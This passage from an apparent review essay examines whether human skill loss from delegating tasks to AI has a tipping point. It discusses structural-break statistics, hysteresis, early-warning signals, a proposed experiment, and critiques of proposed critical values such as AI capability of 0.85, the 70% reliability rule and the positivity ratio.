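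In Hansen's example, the plot for the volatility of US economic growth has a sharp V in 1983. The plot for an equation that forecasts growth has only a shallow dip, lowest at the end of 1980. The 90% confidence interval for that break is 1979 to 1982 by one standard method and 1981 to 2011 by another.

### Why the ordinary test fails

A search for the best-fitting breakpoint always returns one, even when the data are a straight line with random scatter. An ordinary significance test comparing the fit with and without the break can't reliably show whether the break is real, because it assumes that the researcher chose the breakpoint before seeing the data. The search instead picks the best-fitting breakpoint from many candidates, and that one may fit best by chance.

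The usual theory for comparing the two models also does not apply, because τ does not exist if there is no break. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derives the correct cutoffs. In the simplest case, where only one parameter may change, the 5% cutoff is 3.79 for a break fixed in advance at the midpoint and 8.68 for a search over the middle 70% of the data (Andrews, 2003). A researcher who searched but applied the ordinary cutoff would find a "significant" break in roughly 40% of large data sets that had none.

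Several economists had suggested that the trend in US output changed after the Second World War, perhaps because of the oil shock of the early 1970s. A search of the data for the strongest break found one that scored 6.14, above the conventional cutoff of 3.1. In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) simulated 1,000 series with no break and searched each one in the same way. More than 40% of them scored above 6.14, and the correct cutoff for such a search was 10.2.

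Robert Davies devised a correction that needs no simulation. For a one-sided test, it gives an upper limit on the true p-value:

p ≤ Φ(−M) + V × exp(−M²/2) / √(8π)

*M* is the largest test statistic found in the search, and Φ(−M) is its ordinary p-value. *V* is the total amount the statistic rises and falls as the candidate breakpoint moves along the scale, so the correction is larger when the search covers many different possibilities. With M = 2.5 and V = 4, the ordinary p-value is 0.006 and the corrected p-value is at most 0.041. Davies extended the approach to ordinary linear regression in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (2002). *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) used the test to check whether a relationship in stellar data followed one line or two.

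Even corrected cutoffs can be too lenient in small samples. In Hansen's growth equation, Andrews's test gives a p-value of 0.008 for a break, but a simulation based on the actual data gives 0.106. Most studies of AI and skill have far fewer than the roughly 200 observations per series in that example. The simplest remedy is to find the breakpoint in one group of people and test it in another, since the ordinary test is valid when the breakpoint was not chosen using the data being tested.

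A statistically significant break isn't evidence of a jump. Tests for a break compare a broken line with a straight one, so a smooth curve can also produce a significant result. The forgetting curve, for example, would easily do so.

### A step or a steep curve

Suppose skill falls from 90 to 20 around a delegation of 0.60, either in one step or along a steep S-curve.

| Delegation | Score with a step | Score with a steep curve |
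|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.55 | 90 | 89.5 |
| 0.58 | 90 | 82 |
| 0.59 | 90 | 71 |
| 0.61 | 20 | 39 |
| 0.62 | 20 | 28 |
| 0.65 | 20 | 20.5 |

Testing ten people who delegate 0.59 of their tasks would probably distinguish a threshold from a steep decline, but testing thousands at 0.50 and 0.70 would not. Keeping people at 0.59 is difficult because, in a job with 100 tasks a week, delegating one more task moves them to 0.60. If people's actual delegation varies around the intended level with a standard deviation of 0.02, a true threshold produces an average skill score of about 79 at an intended level of 0.58, and the results look like a curve.

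Fong and colleagues call the question of whether a jump occurs at the threshold "especially challenging". Their simulations, which used yes-or-no outcomes for 250 people, also show that such data locate a threshold poorly. If people's delegation varied with a standard deviation of 0.25, the middle half of the threshold estimates would cover a range of about 0.05 for a plain step, 0.16 for a change of slope and 0.23 for a step combined with a change of slope. Doubling the number of people halved the range for the step but reduced it by only about a third for the change of slope.

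Data can only put an upper limit on the width of the fall, because a steeper curve would also fit the measurements, however close together they are. That may be enough in practice, since an employer has little reason to distinguish a step from a fall that takes place within 0.01. Whether the fall is reversible matters much more, and that depends on whether there are two stable states.

### Signs of two stable states

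With two stable states, most people should end up either skilled or dependent, so a graph of their unaided scores would have two peaks. But persistent habits can produce the same graph. In one set of simulations by Frigerio and colleagues, skills divide into a cluster near the top and another near the bottom even though crowding leaves the population only one possible long-run outcome. Differences in training or a test that is too easy for one group could also produce two peaks.

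People with intermediate skill are more informative. If they are near a boundary between two stable states, they should drift towards one peak of the skill distribution or the other while conditions stay the same, whereas on a steep curve somebody held at the midpoint would stay there.

A sudden drop in skill is also ambiguous evidence of a threshold. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) lists several ways a system can change abruptly without slowly approaching a tipping point. A large outside shock or a run of bad luck may push it into another state, or the underlying conditions may change quickly. If a company switched all its staff to a new AI tool in one weekend, a sharp fall in skill over the following months could simply reflect the sharp rise in delegation.

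Hysteresis is stronger evidence, but slow learning can look like it. Suppose a worker's score always moves towards 100 − 50D, where D is delegation, and closes a tenth of the remaining gap each week. This worker has no tipping point. An experimenter raises delegation to 0.8 in steps of 0.2, then lowers it.

| Time at each level | Score at 0.4 on the way up | Score at 0.4 on the way down |
|---|---|---|
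| 4 weeks | 91 | 76 |
| 26 weeks | 81 | 79 |

The 15-point difference in the first row is a delay that can be mistaken for hysteresis. It almost disappears when the worker has time to settle, whereas a difference between two stable states would remain. To avoid this mistake in their simulations, Frigerio and colleagues gave each person about 1,200 chances to reconsider how they worked before taking measurements and changing the benefit of AI again. Researchers studying real workers could not wait that long.

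Recovery from small disturbances also slows near a tipping point, where almost all of a disturbance remains from one week to the next. If half of a disturbance remains after each week, a loss of eight points shrinks to one point in three weeks. If 90% remains, the same recovery takes about 20 weeks. Researchers could test for this slowing by keeping people away from a task for a week and timing how long they take to regain their earlier performance. But Boettiger and Hastings point out that some systems also slow down before changes that are not catastrophic. A worker may also recover slowly just because the task is hard or opportunities to practise are rare.

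### Early-warning signals

Slower recovery should show up in routine performance records. Small disturbances accumulate before they fade, so scores vary more and each score correlates more strongly with the one before it (higher autocorrelation). In the simplest model, when the share of a disturbance that survives each week rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of the scores roughly quadruples. Ecologists have proposed both changes as early warnings of collapse in lakes, fisheries and coral reefs.

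Boettiger and Hastings measured how often such warnings would be wrong. They took one simulated and two real records of systems approaching a sudden change. To each record they fitted two models, one stable and one approaching a tipping point. They then generated 500 artificial records from each model and checked whether rising variance could distinguish the two sets.

| Record | Measurements | Collapses caught with 5% false alarms | False alarms when catching 90% of collapses |
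|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5% | 81% |
| Start of an ice age | 121 | 5.4% | 93% |

For the water fleas and the ice age, rising variance detects the collapses little better than guessing. A method that compares how well the two models fit the whole record detects 34% of the water flea collapses and 100% of the ice age ones, with a false alarm rate of 5%. But it needs the right model of the tipping point, which nobody has for human skill.

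Even the best result for variance in the right-hand column would be of little use to a hospital group. Suppose it monitors 100 departments, of which five are approaching a collapse. A warning that detects 90% of collapses but also goes off in 49% of healthy departments would identify four or five of them and produce about 47 false alarms, so only one alarm in 11 would be correct. To collect 40 measurements, each department would have to run weekly unaided tests for nine months.

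Studying only known collapses can make warning signs seem more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), the same two researchers simulated populations under constant conditions and selected 266 that had died out by chance. Variance and autocorrelation had often risen beforehand, because a population that is about to die out by chance must first move unusually far from its normal size. A researcher who studied only professions that had lost their skills could make the same error. Repeated experiments avoid it because they include the cases where no collapse occurred. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) concludes that it may never be possible to detect purely random collapses in advance.

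### Tests proposed for AI use

Huang and Vishnoi describe how to test their model on people who do many similar tasks. In each period, researchers would record the share of tasks a learner delegates to AI and the average loss (a measure of error from 0 to 1) on the tasks the learner does alone. They would estimate skill as 1 minus the square root of that loss. Huang and Vishnoi also recommend randomly chosen tasks that the learner must do without AI, because people may otherwise keep the easy tasks and delegate the hard ones.

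They illustrate the method with invented data for four periods of 50 tasks each, and an AI with a skill of 0.80.

| Period | Delegation | Loss when working alone | Estimated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.102 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.130 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.160 | 0.60 |

The changes from one period to the next imply a forgetting parameter, Δ, of about 2.4 and a delegation response speed, κ, of about 4.6. With these values, the boundary for a learner as skilled as the AI is at a delegation of just under 0.10, and it can only be lower for a learner with a skill of 0.70. This learner began with a delegation of 0.20, which is above the boundary, so the model predicts growing dependence.

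Real data of this size would be too noisy for the calculation. Suppose losses on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 40 unaided tasks in the first period and 38 in the second, the estimated change in skill has a standard error of about 0.04, twice the 0.02 change in the table. Researchers would need several hundred unaided tasks per period, or many similar learners.

The fit also can't show that a boundary exists. Huang and Vishnoi's equations contain a boundary for every AI skill strictly between 0 and 1, so fitting them to any learner will produce one. The invented learner's skill falls by two, four and four points out of 100, and a gradual decline would explain those drops just as well.

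Distinguishing a threshold from a steep decline would require testing predictions about how learners' skill and reliance on AI change over time. Huang and Vishnoi expect learners above the fitted boundary to delegate more and lose skill, and those below it to delegate less and improve. Near the boundary, a small change, such as delayed access to AI, should alter the long-run outcome for some people. A better AI should lower the boundary. They accept that their account would be weakened if people's starting side of the boundary did not predict their later skill, or if early reliance had no effect on people who started out equally skilled.

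Frigerio and colleagues propose a test that needs only one round of measurements. In their model, the average skill of people who currently work unaided exceeds that of current AI users by

skill gap = variance of skill / [(1 − η) × x(1 − x)]

where *x* is the share of people using AI and η is the skill that permanent users would keep. If 40% use AI, η is 0 and the variance is 0.06, the gap should be 0.06/0.24, or 0.25 on a scale where full skill is 1.

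The relation holds however people decide when to use AI, provided that the population has settled. It is a good test of how the model treats practice and forgetting, but it can't show whether there is a tipping point, because it holds in populations with one stable state and in those with two. Researchers would need a separate estimate of η, since otherwise they could choose a value that makes the equation fit. Differences in talent and random errors in the test would both add to the variance. If test error accounted for 0.02 of the 0.06, the corrected prediction would be a gap of 0.17.

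The size of the gap between experts and dependent users is more informative about tipping, because the persistent habits that widen the gap also weaken the feedback. Under the model's baseline settings, a gap of more than about 73% of the maximum, 1 − η, would mean that the population has no tipping point, so a wide gap would be evidence against a collective collapse.

### A study that could decide

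An experiment that only assigned people different levels of delegation would miss the feedback that produces the jump in the main models. A decisive study therefore needs one part in which researchers set the level of delegation and another in which people choose it themselves.

Researchers could train 600 people to the same standard on a task, then randomly assign each person to delegate a fixed share of their work to an AI: 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75%. Software would choose which tasks to delegate, so that nobody could keep the easy ones. Every two weeks, participants would take a short unaided test on new problems and be paid for correct answers to encourage them to persist.

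Once scores had levelled off, half of each group would move up to 90% delegation for six months and then return to their original level, while the other half stayed at that level throughout. Both halves would then delegate the same share of their work and differ only in their past delegation. With 50 people in each half and a standard deviation of 10 points, the study could reliably detect a lasting difference of about six points.

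In the other part, another 600 people would choose how much to delegate. Researchers would randomly assign each person an AI with a capability of 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 or 0.90, perhaps by adding errors to a better one. For the first month, half of each group would have to delegate 10% of their work and the other half 40%. After that, everyone would choose freely. Later, some people at each capability would use an AI at 0.98 for six months and then return to their original one.

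If skill dropped sharply between two neighbouring levels, the researchers would recruit new people and test them at closely spaced levels within that interval. Using new people would make this a fair test of the apparent break in the first group's results.

Before starting, the researchers would publish how they planned to find a break, how large a drop would count as a jump, and how long scores had to stay level to count as settled. They would also publish each side's predictions. Supporters of a single critical value would have to commit to a narrow range of AI capability around 0.85. Supporters of varying tipping points would have to predict who would become dependent, based on people's skill, forgetting and early delegation. Otherwise they could explain a drop at any level afterwards.

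| Result when people choose how much to delegate | One critical value | Varying tipping points | Gradual decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at higher AI capability | Drops near 0.85 for almost everyone | Drops at different capabilities for different people | Falls without a jump |
| Effect of early delegation | Barely moves the drop | Moves the drop, as predicted in advance | Fades with time |
| Skill after a spell with a better AI | Stays low if the original AI was below 0.85 | Stays low for people who crossed their boundary | Returns to the level of those who never had the better AI |

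A sudden drop in skill in the fixed part would be surprising and would suggest a threshold in learning or forgetting itself. If skill fell smoothly in the fixed part but dropped suddenly when people could choose how much to delegate, that would be strong evidence of feedback between skill and delegation.

Finding no jump would be harder to interpret, because the drop might lie between two of the levels or take longer than the study lasted. In the equations, when capability is just above the critical level, skill can even rise for a while before it falls.

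### Ethical and practical limits

Researchers can't ethically push surgeons or pilots until their skills collapse to find out where that happens. They could stop the experiment for anyone whose score fell too low, but they wouldn't learn where those people's skills would have levelled off, and the scores of those who remained would overstate the group's skill.

The experiment would be safer if researchers taught volunteers a new skill, such as diagnosing faults in an imaginary machine, and offered retraining at the end. But a skill that people learned last month may fade differently from one they have used for 20 years. Researchers could use a simulator to test experienced professionals without putting patients or passengers at risk, but the professionals would still need protection from losing skills they use at work.

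Time is another obstacle, because moving the same people through six levels and back down, with six months at each, would take five and a half years. Comparing people with different histories, as above, shortens this to about two years, but the researchers would still have to keep using the same version of the AI while much better ones appeared. Some participants would probably use the newer versions on their own, so their real delegation would be higher than the recorded figure. People who struggled might also drop out, which would hide the largest losses.

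The unaided tests also give participants practice. Like the outages in Park and colleagues' simulation, frequent tests could slow the skill loss that researchers are trying to measure, so some participants should take only the first and last tests.

An experiment on individuals also can't test the models in which a whole population tips. To test those, researchers would need dozens of separate organisations with different levels of AI use, because each hospital or firm counts as a single observation, however many people work there. Researchers could more realistically use events that happen anyway. Employers often introduce AI one office at a time, software logs record how much work people delegate, and outages force everyone to work unaided without warning. If employers added a few randomly timed unaided tasks, they could track skill for years at little cost, though other causes would be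 harder to rule out without random assignment.

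## Whether one critical value can hold across domains

An experiment like this could find a threshold for one task, one AI and one group of people. A regulator who wanted a single limit for hospitals, schools and airlines would also need evidence that the same threshold applies in all three. Park and colleagues look for that evidence in four fields.

### Four fields, four rates

Park and colleagues argue that the same equations describe students, endoscopists, drivers who use GPS and airline pilots, with only the forgetting rate and the timescale changing. They calculate each rate from a single loss:

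rate = −ln(1 − loss) / time

| Field | Loss | Period | Forgetting rate | Time to lose half the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
| Endoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 8 months |
| Navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | almost 6 years |
| Aviation | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

This method can fit any single measurement. A loss of 5% among the endoscopists would have given a rate of 0.004 per week, and a loss of 60% a rate of 0.076. A second measurement would test the method. At 0.020 per week, for example, the endoscopists should have lost 38% after 24 weeks.

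Some of the losses are also doubtful. The 30% for navigation comes from a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory over three years. A correlation doesn't measure the size of a loss, so the same −0.68 could accompany an average loss of 2% or 50%. The students took their exam in the same 90-minute session as their practice, so their 17% loss may have come from one session instead of four, which would make the rate 0.19. The aviation figure assumes that nearly all the pilots would have passed the test at some earlier time, but they took it only once.

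Park and colleagues describe the endoscopists' use of AI as continuous, but the system was on in only about 53% of eligible colonoscopies. The rate calculated for the endoscopists therefore reflects both how fast skill fades and how much they delegated. If the two multiply, as they do in the model, the forgetting rate itself would be about 0.037 per week, nearly twice the published value.

In the same units, the rates differ by far more than the factor of 25 that Park and colleagues report. Endoscopy's rate is about 43 times aviation's. The students' rate would be about 100 times aviation's if they had one session a week, and about 500 times if they had one every weekday.

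The simulations behind K* use forgetting rates from 0.01 to 0.10 per step. If a step is a month, the rate for endoscopy is within this range, the rate for navigation is at its lower edge, and the rate for aviation is a fifth of the minimum. If a step is a week, the rate for navigation is also below the range. The published range for K* therefore doesn't cover skills that fade this slowly.

Even so, the printed equations give some support to a common critical value. Suppose that each step is a month, and that pilots and endoscopists learn equally fast and both start with a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of 0.1. Skill then collapses once AI capability exceeds about 0.78 at the pilots' forgetting rate and about 0.70 at the endoscopists' rate, even though the two rates differ by a factor of 43.

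The two values are close because both groups start with the same skill and delegation. At the baseline settings, delegation rises whenever AI capability exceeds a person's skill minus their delegation, which starts at 0.7, and delegation responds much faster than skill does. Lowering the starting delegation from 0.10 to 0.02 moved the critical value twice as much as this difference in forgetting did. Professions might therefore share a critical value if their members started out equally skilled and equally reliant on AI, but Park and colleagues have no data showing that they do.

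### The 70% rule for imperfect aids

Automation researchers proposed a general critical value long before K*. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon asked how reliable an automated aid, such as an alarm, has to be before people do better with it than without it. They combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored most of them as 1 if the aid helped significantly, −1 if it harmed significantly and 0 otherwise. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

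Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a system that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which were in the original analysis, and measured the size of each effect in standard deviations. Their line was

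effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The estimated effect of the aids crosses zero at 65% reliability, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in the effects, and aids of similar reliability had very different results.

| Task | Reliability of the aid | Effect on performance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
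| Simulated aircraft flight | 60% | −2.37 to +0.37 |
| Operating a drone | 64% | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| Air traffic control | 67% | +0.07 |
| Artificial visual search | 67% | +2.89 and +3.23 |
| Helicopter flight | 70% | 0 and +0.97 |

All the negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, which used very similar tasks. The other ten studies alone would show no point at which aids become harmful. The 65% figure therefore depends heavily on how often people in one laboratory had to watch for alarms while flying a simulated aircraft.

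The figure also marks a break-even point, not a sharp threshold. On Rein and colleagues' line, an aid that is 64% reliable lowers performance by 0.09 standard deviations, and one that is 66% reliable raises it by 0.05.

Reliability is hard to define in the same way for every system. Suppose an alarm catches 80 of 100 real conflicts, gives 120 false alarms and correctly stays silent for 800 harmless pairs of aircraft. It is right in 880 of 1,020 cases, or 86%. But most of those harmless pairs may be so far apart that no controller would have worried about them. If they don't count, the alarm is right in 80 of 220 cases, or 36%. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with the real conflict detector. Its reliability was above their confidence interval when all the correct silences were included and below it when none were.

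AI capability has a similar weakness, since an AI's average score depends on which tests, and how many easy questions, go into it.

Even an aid that is less than 70% reliable can help with one task while harming another. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) reports an experiment in which people monitored a system while doing two other tasks, either with no alarm or with one that was between 68.75% and 93.75% reliable. Every alarm improved monitoring, but people with the least reliable one had to work harder at dividing their attention, and their relative performance on one of the other tasks declined. Whether that alarm was better than none depends on how much the other task matters.

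Park and colleagues' loop also requires people to delegate more as machines improve. Schuler and Yang found that they do in *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*. They narrowed 10,328 research records to eight in which people followed a diagnostic aid without checking the underlying data. For each extra percentage point of reliability, people followed the aid blindly about 0.8 percentage points more often. This supports the direction of the effect, but Schuler and Yang fitted only straight lines, so they could not have found a level of reliability at which people suddenly stop checking.

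### Machines that inform and machines that choose

Another proposed boundary separates machines that give people information from machines that select an action for them. In medicine, the first kind might flag an abnormal symptom or suggest a diagnosis, while the second would recommend a treatment. The boundary comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which found that more automation improved performance as long as the machine worked but made it worse when the machine failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

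The meta-analysis measured these relationships with rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Across all the relevant experiments, the degree of automation correlated with performance at 0.51 when the machine worked and −0.34 when people had to take over from it. The correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared machines on both sides of the boundary. People seemed to cope much worse with a failure if the machine had been choosing for them.

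The −0.90 is limited evidence because only two of those six experiments measured how well people took over. The meta-analysis also reduced each experiment's results to ranks, which record whether people did better or worse but not by how much, so it can't show whether performance drops abruptly at the boundary or declines a little further. Most of the participants were students.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with different amounts of automated help. More automation improved their awareness of the situation, although the effect predicts a decline. The study found neither the expected reduction in workload nor worse performance after failures.

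Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a fair test, mainly because the wrong thing had failed. The crews' automated assistant kept working throughout, while a valve in the plant failed to close. It would be unsurprising if a better assistant helped people deal with a broken valve. They also objected that:

- the awareness measure asked which readings mattered, not what the readings currently were
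- the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved
- eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference
- the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

The first objection is strong, since the lumberjack effect is about losing the machine's help. But the reply defends the effect only against this one study. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call its relevance to such work an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in their answer, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They had already argued, in an exchange with another researcher, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not predict what happens in a power plant at all.

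Even if the boundary between informing and choosing is real, it does not fully predict deskilling. The AI in the Polish colonoscopy centres only pointed out possible adenomas and left the decision to the endoscopist, yet unaided detection still fell. The experiments in the meta-analysis tested people during or soon after a period of automation, so their poor performance when taking over may reflect a lapse of attention rather than lost skill.

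Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, propose a different general rule, the cliff-edge principle. They recommend keeping people in control of a task until a machine can do all of it with no human backup, and then automating it in one step. Until then, a car's sensors might warn the driver about the distance to the car in front without controlling the speed. They allow exceptions for narrow functions such as stability control.

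The cliff-edge principle is a recommendation to avoid the stage at which a machine does most of a task but still needs someone to take over when it fails. Despite its name, it involves no measured cliff. It conflicts with a simple cap on AI capability, because a cap of 0.85 would permit a machine that handles most cases and leaves the rest to an inattentive human, the arrangement Young and Stanton most want to avoid.

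### A precise number from borrowed equations

The best-known false threshold in psychology was a ratio of positive to negative emotions. Fredrickson and Losada (2005), in *Positive Affect and the Complex Dynamics of Human Flourishing*, claimed that people flourish when they experience at least 2.9013 positive emotions for every negative one. They asked 188 students to report their emotions daily for about a month. The average ratio was above 2.9 among students whom a questionnaire classed as flourishing and below 2.9 among the others.

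The students' reports did not produce the figure of 2.9013. It came from equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had published in 1963 as a simplified model of a fluid heated from below. Losada had already applied them to conversations in business teams. In Lorenz's model, steady circulation becomes unstable when a quantity called *r*, which measures the strength of the heating, reaches

r = σ(σ + b + 3) / (σ − b − 1)

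Here σ and *b* describe the fluid and the shape of its circulation. Lorenz used σ = 10 and *b* = 8/3, which give a critical *r* of 24.74. Losada's method subtracts 17 from this and divides by *b* to get a ratio of emotions of 2.9013.

Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, pointed out that nothing connected these equations with emotions. Losada had not shown that feelings change over time as the equations require, and had kept the values of σ and *b* that Lorenz chose to illustrate the behaviour of a fluid. The critical ratio's four decimal places therefore came from a calculation that had no bearing on people. With *b* = 2, the ratio would be 2.21, and with σ = 12 it would be 3.17.

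The students' data can't support 2.9013 as a critical value either. Any cutoff between the two groups' averages would have separated them just as well, and a difference between averages doesn't show that anything changes abruptly at a particular ratio.

In *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios* (2013), Fredrickson accepted that the mathematical model was questionable and stopped defending it, but maintained that other evidence linked higher ratios with better mental health, at least up to a point. The journal withdrew the modelling and the critical values based on it. Emotions and wellbeing may well be gradually related, but such a relationship would not be evidence for a tipping point.

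Park and colleagues make a better case than Fredrickson and Losada because they designed their equations to describe learning and forgetting, published their code, proposed ways to test the threshold and called it a hypothesis. But in both cases, the critical number depends on settings nobody measured in the people it is supposed to describe. In Park and colleagues' model, these settings are the starting levels of skill and delegation and how strongly people respond to better AI.

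### The search for common thresholds in ecology

Ecologists have much more data on thresholds than skill researchers do. Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020), in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, examined 36 meta-analyses with more than 4,600 measurements of how natural communities respond to pressures such as warming and pollution. Responses rarely became disproportionately large or variable above some level of pressure, as they should have if thresholds were common. In most cases, the effects grew steadily as the pressure increased.

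However, Hillebrand and colleagues also simulated data that did contain thresholds, and found that small amounts of variation were enough to hide them, so their results don't show that ecosystems lack thresholds. A lake may still tip at a certain level of pollution, even if that level differs too much between lakes for a common value to emerge. Either way, a manager with no data on a particular lake can't look up its threshold in a general table.

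Hillebrand and colleagues went further and concluded that scientists are unlikely to be able to quantify a "safe operating space", a range of pressures that ecosystems can tolerate. In *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*, Lade and colleagues (2021) disagreed, arguing that if researchers know how damage grows with pressure, society can decide how much damage is acceptable and set a limit there, whether or not there is a sharp threshold.

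A hospital could set a limit on AI use to protect skill even if skill loss had no tipping point. If detection fell by one percentage point for every additional 10% of colonoscopies done with AI, and the hospital would accept a loss of three points, it could limit AI to 30% of them. The limit would depend on the measured relationship and on how much risk the hospital accepts, so another hospital could reasonably choose a different one.

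### When a critical value carries over

Some critical values apply very widely. Every infectious disease, including measles and influenza, spreads when each case causes more than one new case on average and dies out when each causes fewer than one. But the share of people who must be immune to stop an epidemic varies. About 93% must be immune if each case would infect 15 others in a population without immunity, but about 33% is enough if each would infect only 1.5.

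The general value works because it already combines everything that matters, including how contagious the disease is and how often people meet. The equivalent for the loop between skill and delegation is its gain, the factor by which a loss grows on each trip round. The critical gain is 1 in any profession. The gain depends on AI capability, but also on how fast skills fade, how much people already delegate and how freely they can delegate more. The AI capability at which the gain reaches 1 should therefore differ between professions, just as the necessary level of immunity differs between diseases.

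A critical value from one field is more likely to be useful in another if researchers can measure the same variable in both, state how much the value varies, use it to predict new results, and explain why it takes the value it does.

| Proposed value | Same variable everywhere? | Stated spread | Success with new data | What fixes the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability of 0.85 | Only if test scores reflect real work | 0.82 to 0.92, from simulations | No test so far | Model settings, including the starting point |
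| Aid reliability of 70% | No, it depends on which correct silences count | 63% to 77%, later 39% to 72% | Similar value, but from mostly the same studies | The tasks in a few experiments |
| Boundary between informing and choosing | Yes, in broad terms | None, as it is a category | Disputed in a nuclear simulator | Choosing may keep people aware of the situation |
| Positivity ratio of 2.9013 | Yes, if people report emotions consistently | None | None for the exact value | Settings borrowed from a fluid |

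How much the critical value varies matters most to people who have to apply it. Park and colleagues got their range of 0.82 to 0.92 by changing the settings of their model, not by comparing professions. Finding the range across professions would require experiments in several of them, and a fair test would be to predict the critical value for the next profession before measuring it.

A formula for the threshold may carry over across domains better than a single number. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, for example, the boundary for a learner as good as the AI depends on the AI's capability and on how fast the skill fades compared with how fast practice builds it. Researchers could measure both in radiology and in translation, use the same formula to predict a different boundary for each, and test those predictions.

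### A rough figure for planning

The strongest argument for a general value is that institutions often have to act before anyone has measured the right one. Measuring a separate threshold for every profession could take years, and AI is improving much faster than that. Engineers use standard safety margins when they don't know the exact strength of a material, and a rough limit for AI could serve the same purpose. In Park and colleagues' model, the danger also grows as AI approaches human performance. That is plausible even if the exact value is wrong, since people have more reason to delegate to a machine that is nearly as good as they are.

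Such a figure would be less useful the more professions differ. Suppose the true critical values for 100 professions are spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.95. A limit of 0.85 would be too high for 60 of them. A limit of 0.70 would protect them all, but most could safely use more AI than it allows.

Acting too early does much less harm if the figure triggers a test instead of a ban. Once a tool reaches 70% of expert performance on a task, a hospital could require staff who use it to do a sample of cases without it every few months. If their skills held up, the hospital would have lost a few hours of AI assistance. If their scores fell, it would have found the problem early and begun to collect the data it needs to set its own limit.

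The leading general-purpose models are already past 0.85, so planning around that figure would put almost every profession that uses them, from translators to surgeons, in the same category. The figure could still help with specialised tools that remain below it. For general-purpose models, an institution deciding where to test first would learn more from how much work its staff already delegate and how quickly their skills fade.
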